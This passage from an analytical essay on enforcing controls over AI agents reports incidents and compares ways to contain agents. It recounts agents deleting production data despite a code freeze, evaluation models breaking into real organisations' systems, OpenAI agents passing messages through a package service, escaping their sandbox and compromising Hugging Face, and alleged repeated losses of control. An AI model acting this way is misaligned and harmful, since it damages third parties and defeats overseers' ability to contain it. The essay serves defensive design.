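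A code freeze is a period in which nobody may change a running system. Bhardwaj and colleagues, citing the AI Incident Database, report that the agent had acknowledged the instruction not to touch production, but that nothing enforced it before the agent's commands reached the database. Wang, Li and Tian blame overly broad write access, which fits this account because withdrawing that access during the freeze would have enforced the instruction. A second entry in the AI Incident Database describes an agent that tried to clear a project's cache and removed an entire drive, while running in a mode that asks for no confirmation. Both accounts are brief and second-hand, so they give little information about what other safeguards were in place.

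Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations relied on a network boundary that didn't exist. The company measures how well its models can break into computer systems by giving them a fictional target and a hidden piece of text to find. The prompt said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company looked for such cases after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had got into the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, four runs reached a database and gained access to several hundred rows of production data.

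This averages about one in 23,500 across all the runs that Anthropic reviewed. At that rate, a thousand trial runs would have had only about a 4% chance of revealing the problem. That may help explain why nobody noticed it between April, when the earliest incidents occurred, and late July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed it either.

The statement in the prompt probably made matters worse. Since it ruled out internet access, the models mostly treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks a clear list of permitted targets would probably have kept the models off the internet. But the models also responded differently when they found signs that a target was real:

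- Claude Opus 4.7 identified the target as real in all four of its runs and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility early on, then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation.
- An internal test model stopped once it had concluded that the target was real, though by then it had already broken in.

Anthropic cautions that three uncontrolled cases can't establish that newer models behave better. But the cases do show that an operator can't treat a model's judgement as an enforcement point. The company says that checking every route to the internet before the evaluations began and monitoring the logs while they ran would have helped expose the problem sooner. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), Anthropic later paused training and strengthened its security procedures.

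OpenAI ran a similar kind of test in environments meant to keep its agents apart from one another and off the internet, but it made an exception. Some tasks required the agents to install software, so OpenAI let them reach a shared internal package service, which could itself download from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents also used this service to leave messages for one another and to get online.

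The company had several chances to intervene before the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives this sequence:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
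- On 5 July, after an outage, responders took the package service offline. Over two days they closed the routes they had found.
- On 7 July, the evaluations resumed. The next day, agents were online again by a different route.
- From 11 to 13 July, agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They ran code on 41 of its server processes and downloaded four private code repositories.
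- On 19 July, another alert led to an investigation, and OpenAI began shutting the evaluation down.

The June alert resembles the report agent's lineage record without the hold, because the record was good enough to identify the source of the activity but the run continued. The July repairs closed particular routes but still let agents use the package service. After the breach, OpenAI first blocked all outbound connections from these environments and later removed the package service from them.

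Most of the evidence about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the May observations and the June alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also relies on the company's report for the earlier signs. OpenAI had little reason to invent failures, so its account is credible, but it may be incomplete.

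IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes a lawsuit that California's attorney general filed on 16 November 2026. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and had made 27 of these cases public. The complaint also alleges that on 20 September OpenAI detected an agent outside its sandbox within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until people intervened. If this is accurate, OpenAI still had no automatic way to stop an agent it had detected outside its sandbox two months after the Hugging Face breach. No court has tested the allegations, and the more than 80 cases are losses of control, not necessarily successful attacks.

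These two sets of evaluations also differ from ordinary business use because the task was to attack a computer system, and both companies had left out safeguards that protect their released products to measure what the models could do. OpenAI later found that using its public product's software and system prompt can reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure in this evaluation more than 100-fold. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour it found. The incidents therefore show how much depends on containment when an operator has switched off the other controls, but not how often a report agent would break out of its environment.

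### Which controls companies have

Cognizant (2026) surveyed 250 people who manage technology spending at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The respondents came from the United States, the United Kingdom and India, and answered in August and September 2026.

| Finding | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| An agent session had exceeded its expected cost or activity | 97% |
| Such a session had materially affected the budget or operations | 36% |
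| The company had gone over budget on AI | 72% |
| The company had a breaker that stops repeated steps | 32% |
| Most workflows had a defined point where a person steps in | 46% |

Breakers were the least common safeguard on Cognizant's list. The company sells a product for controlling the cost of AI, so it benefits from findings that make runaway agents look common and controls look scarce. Even a session that cost slightly more than expected would count toward the 97%. The 36% with a material effect is more informative, although respondents decided for themselves what was material.

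The survey also measured only whether a company had a control, not whether the control worked or which stages it covered. For example, Bhardwaj and colleagues could have truthfully answered that all 69 of their loops had a time limit.

Studies of agent software provide some evidence from people who aren't selling a product. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a review by Wei, who found that 42 of 70 open-source agent projects still ran some version of an unstructured loop, without an explicit plan of steps. Bhardwaj and colleagues also examined agent software that DeepSeek released in August 2026. It capped the number of rounds, but its documentation listed limits on tokens, price and running time as future features. According to the documentation, the agent itself declares when its work is complete. Neither example shows what companies add when they use such software, so the share of companies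 with working limits at every stage remains unknown.

### Every route, or only the risky ones

OpenAI's technical report concludes that a group of agents may find and exploit a single misconfiguration even in an environment that is otherwise perfectly configured. This is the case for complete mediation, and a short calculation shows why one gap matters so much. Suppose an agent can reach a forbidden effect by several routes, and tries each of them once. If check $l$ on route $r$ misses the attempt with probability $q_{rl}$, and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

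$$P = 1 - \prod_r \Bigl(1 - \prod_l q_{rl}\Bigr)$$

With four routes, two checks on each, and a 5% miss rate per check, $P$ is about 1%. If the operator forgets to check one route, $P$ rises to 100%, and better or additional checks on the other three would not lower it.

The calculation also supports OpenAI's recommendation to put several checks on the same route, but only if the checks fail independently. In Anthropic's evaluations, the prompt and the network settings failed together as safeguards because both were based on the same misunderstanding about internet access.

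Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, argues for a more selective approach. In his view, a rule suits a run-time check when the harm has to be prevented in advance and would be hard to undo. Software must also be able to observe the relevant facts before the action, apply a precise rule to them with little human judgement, and leave clear evidence of what it did. Other rules belong in the design of the system, in human review or in later audits. He illustrates this with an agent that buys supplies for a company:

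| Requirement | Fit for a run-time check | Where Koch places the control |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors receive orders | High | Limited vendor directory, and a check before each order |
| A person approves purchases above €5,000 | High | Approval gate |
| The agent reaches only the systems it needs | High to medium | Narrow credentials, and authorisation of individual actions |
| The ranking of suppliers is fair and open to challenge | Low | Design of the ranking, audits and human review |
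| The company can trace and replay every change | Medium to high | Logging during the run, and review afterwards |

An operator might want the quarterly report to give the client a fair picture. Run-time checks can't ensure this, even if they cover every stage. Software could require every report to contain at least two negative figures, but this would be a poor substitute for an employee who reads the draft. Design can also remove the need for a check. For example, an agent that can't delete customer records doesn't need a rule about when it may delete them.

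Koch would write each rule as a list of seven items:

$$\kappa = \langle a, x, r, \phi, \delta, \epsilon, o \rangle$$

For the report email, $a$ is the report agent, $x$ is sending an email, and $r$ is the client's inbox. The condition $\phi$ requires the recipient to be on the contact list, $\delta$ is the decision to allow or refuse, $\epsilon$ is the signed record of that decision, and $o$ is the person or department responsible for the rule. Naming who was responsible would have been useful in Anthropic's evaluations, where two companies each had a part in the setup and neither had confirmed that the machines were offline. Koch's method is a proposal that he hasn't tested on a working system.

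The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because complete mediation concerns the routes to one effect, while Koch is deciding which rules need enforcement during the run. For the report agent, an operator could insist on covering every route to an external email or a deletion in production, because nobody can reliably undo either. A person could correct mistakes in a test copy or an awkward choice of chart later. Limiting strict checks in this way would also avoid some of the lost tasks and delays they cause.

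The weak point of proportionate coverage is the risk rating. Anthropic acknowledges that a test environment with only fictional targets can look low-risk because it contains nothing of value. The danger came from what the agents could reach outside it. OpenAI's staff also judged what was proportionate when they let the June run continue. An operator should therefore rate an environment by both what it contains and the worst the agent could do if the boundary failed.

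Some routes are beyond any operator's control, such as what the client's own agent does with the report email. Reid and colleagues point out that some failures arise from interactions between agents that no single organisation can control. They advise an organisation in this position to decide whether to deploy the agent at all before choosing which controls to apply.

Both kinds of coverage need maintenance to last. OpenAI warns that production systems change quickly, and that several harmless-looking changes can together open a gap. If someone gives the report agent a calendar tool, the agent can use invitations to send text to people outside the company. The rule on email recipients will still pass its test, but it won't apply to those invitations.
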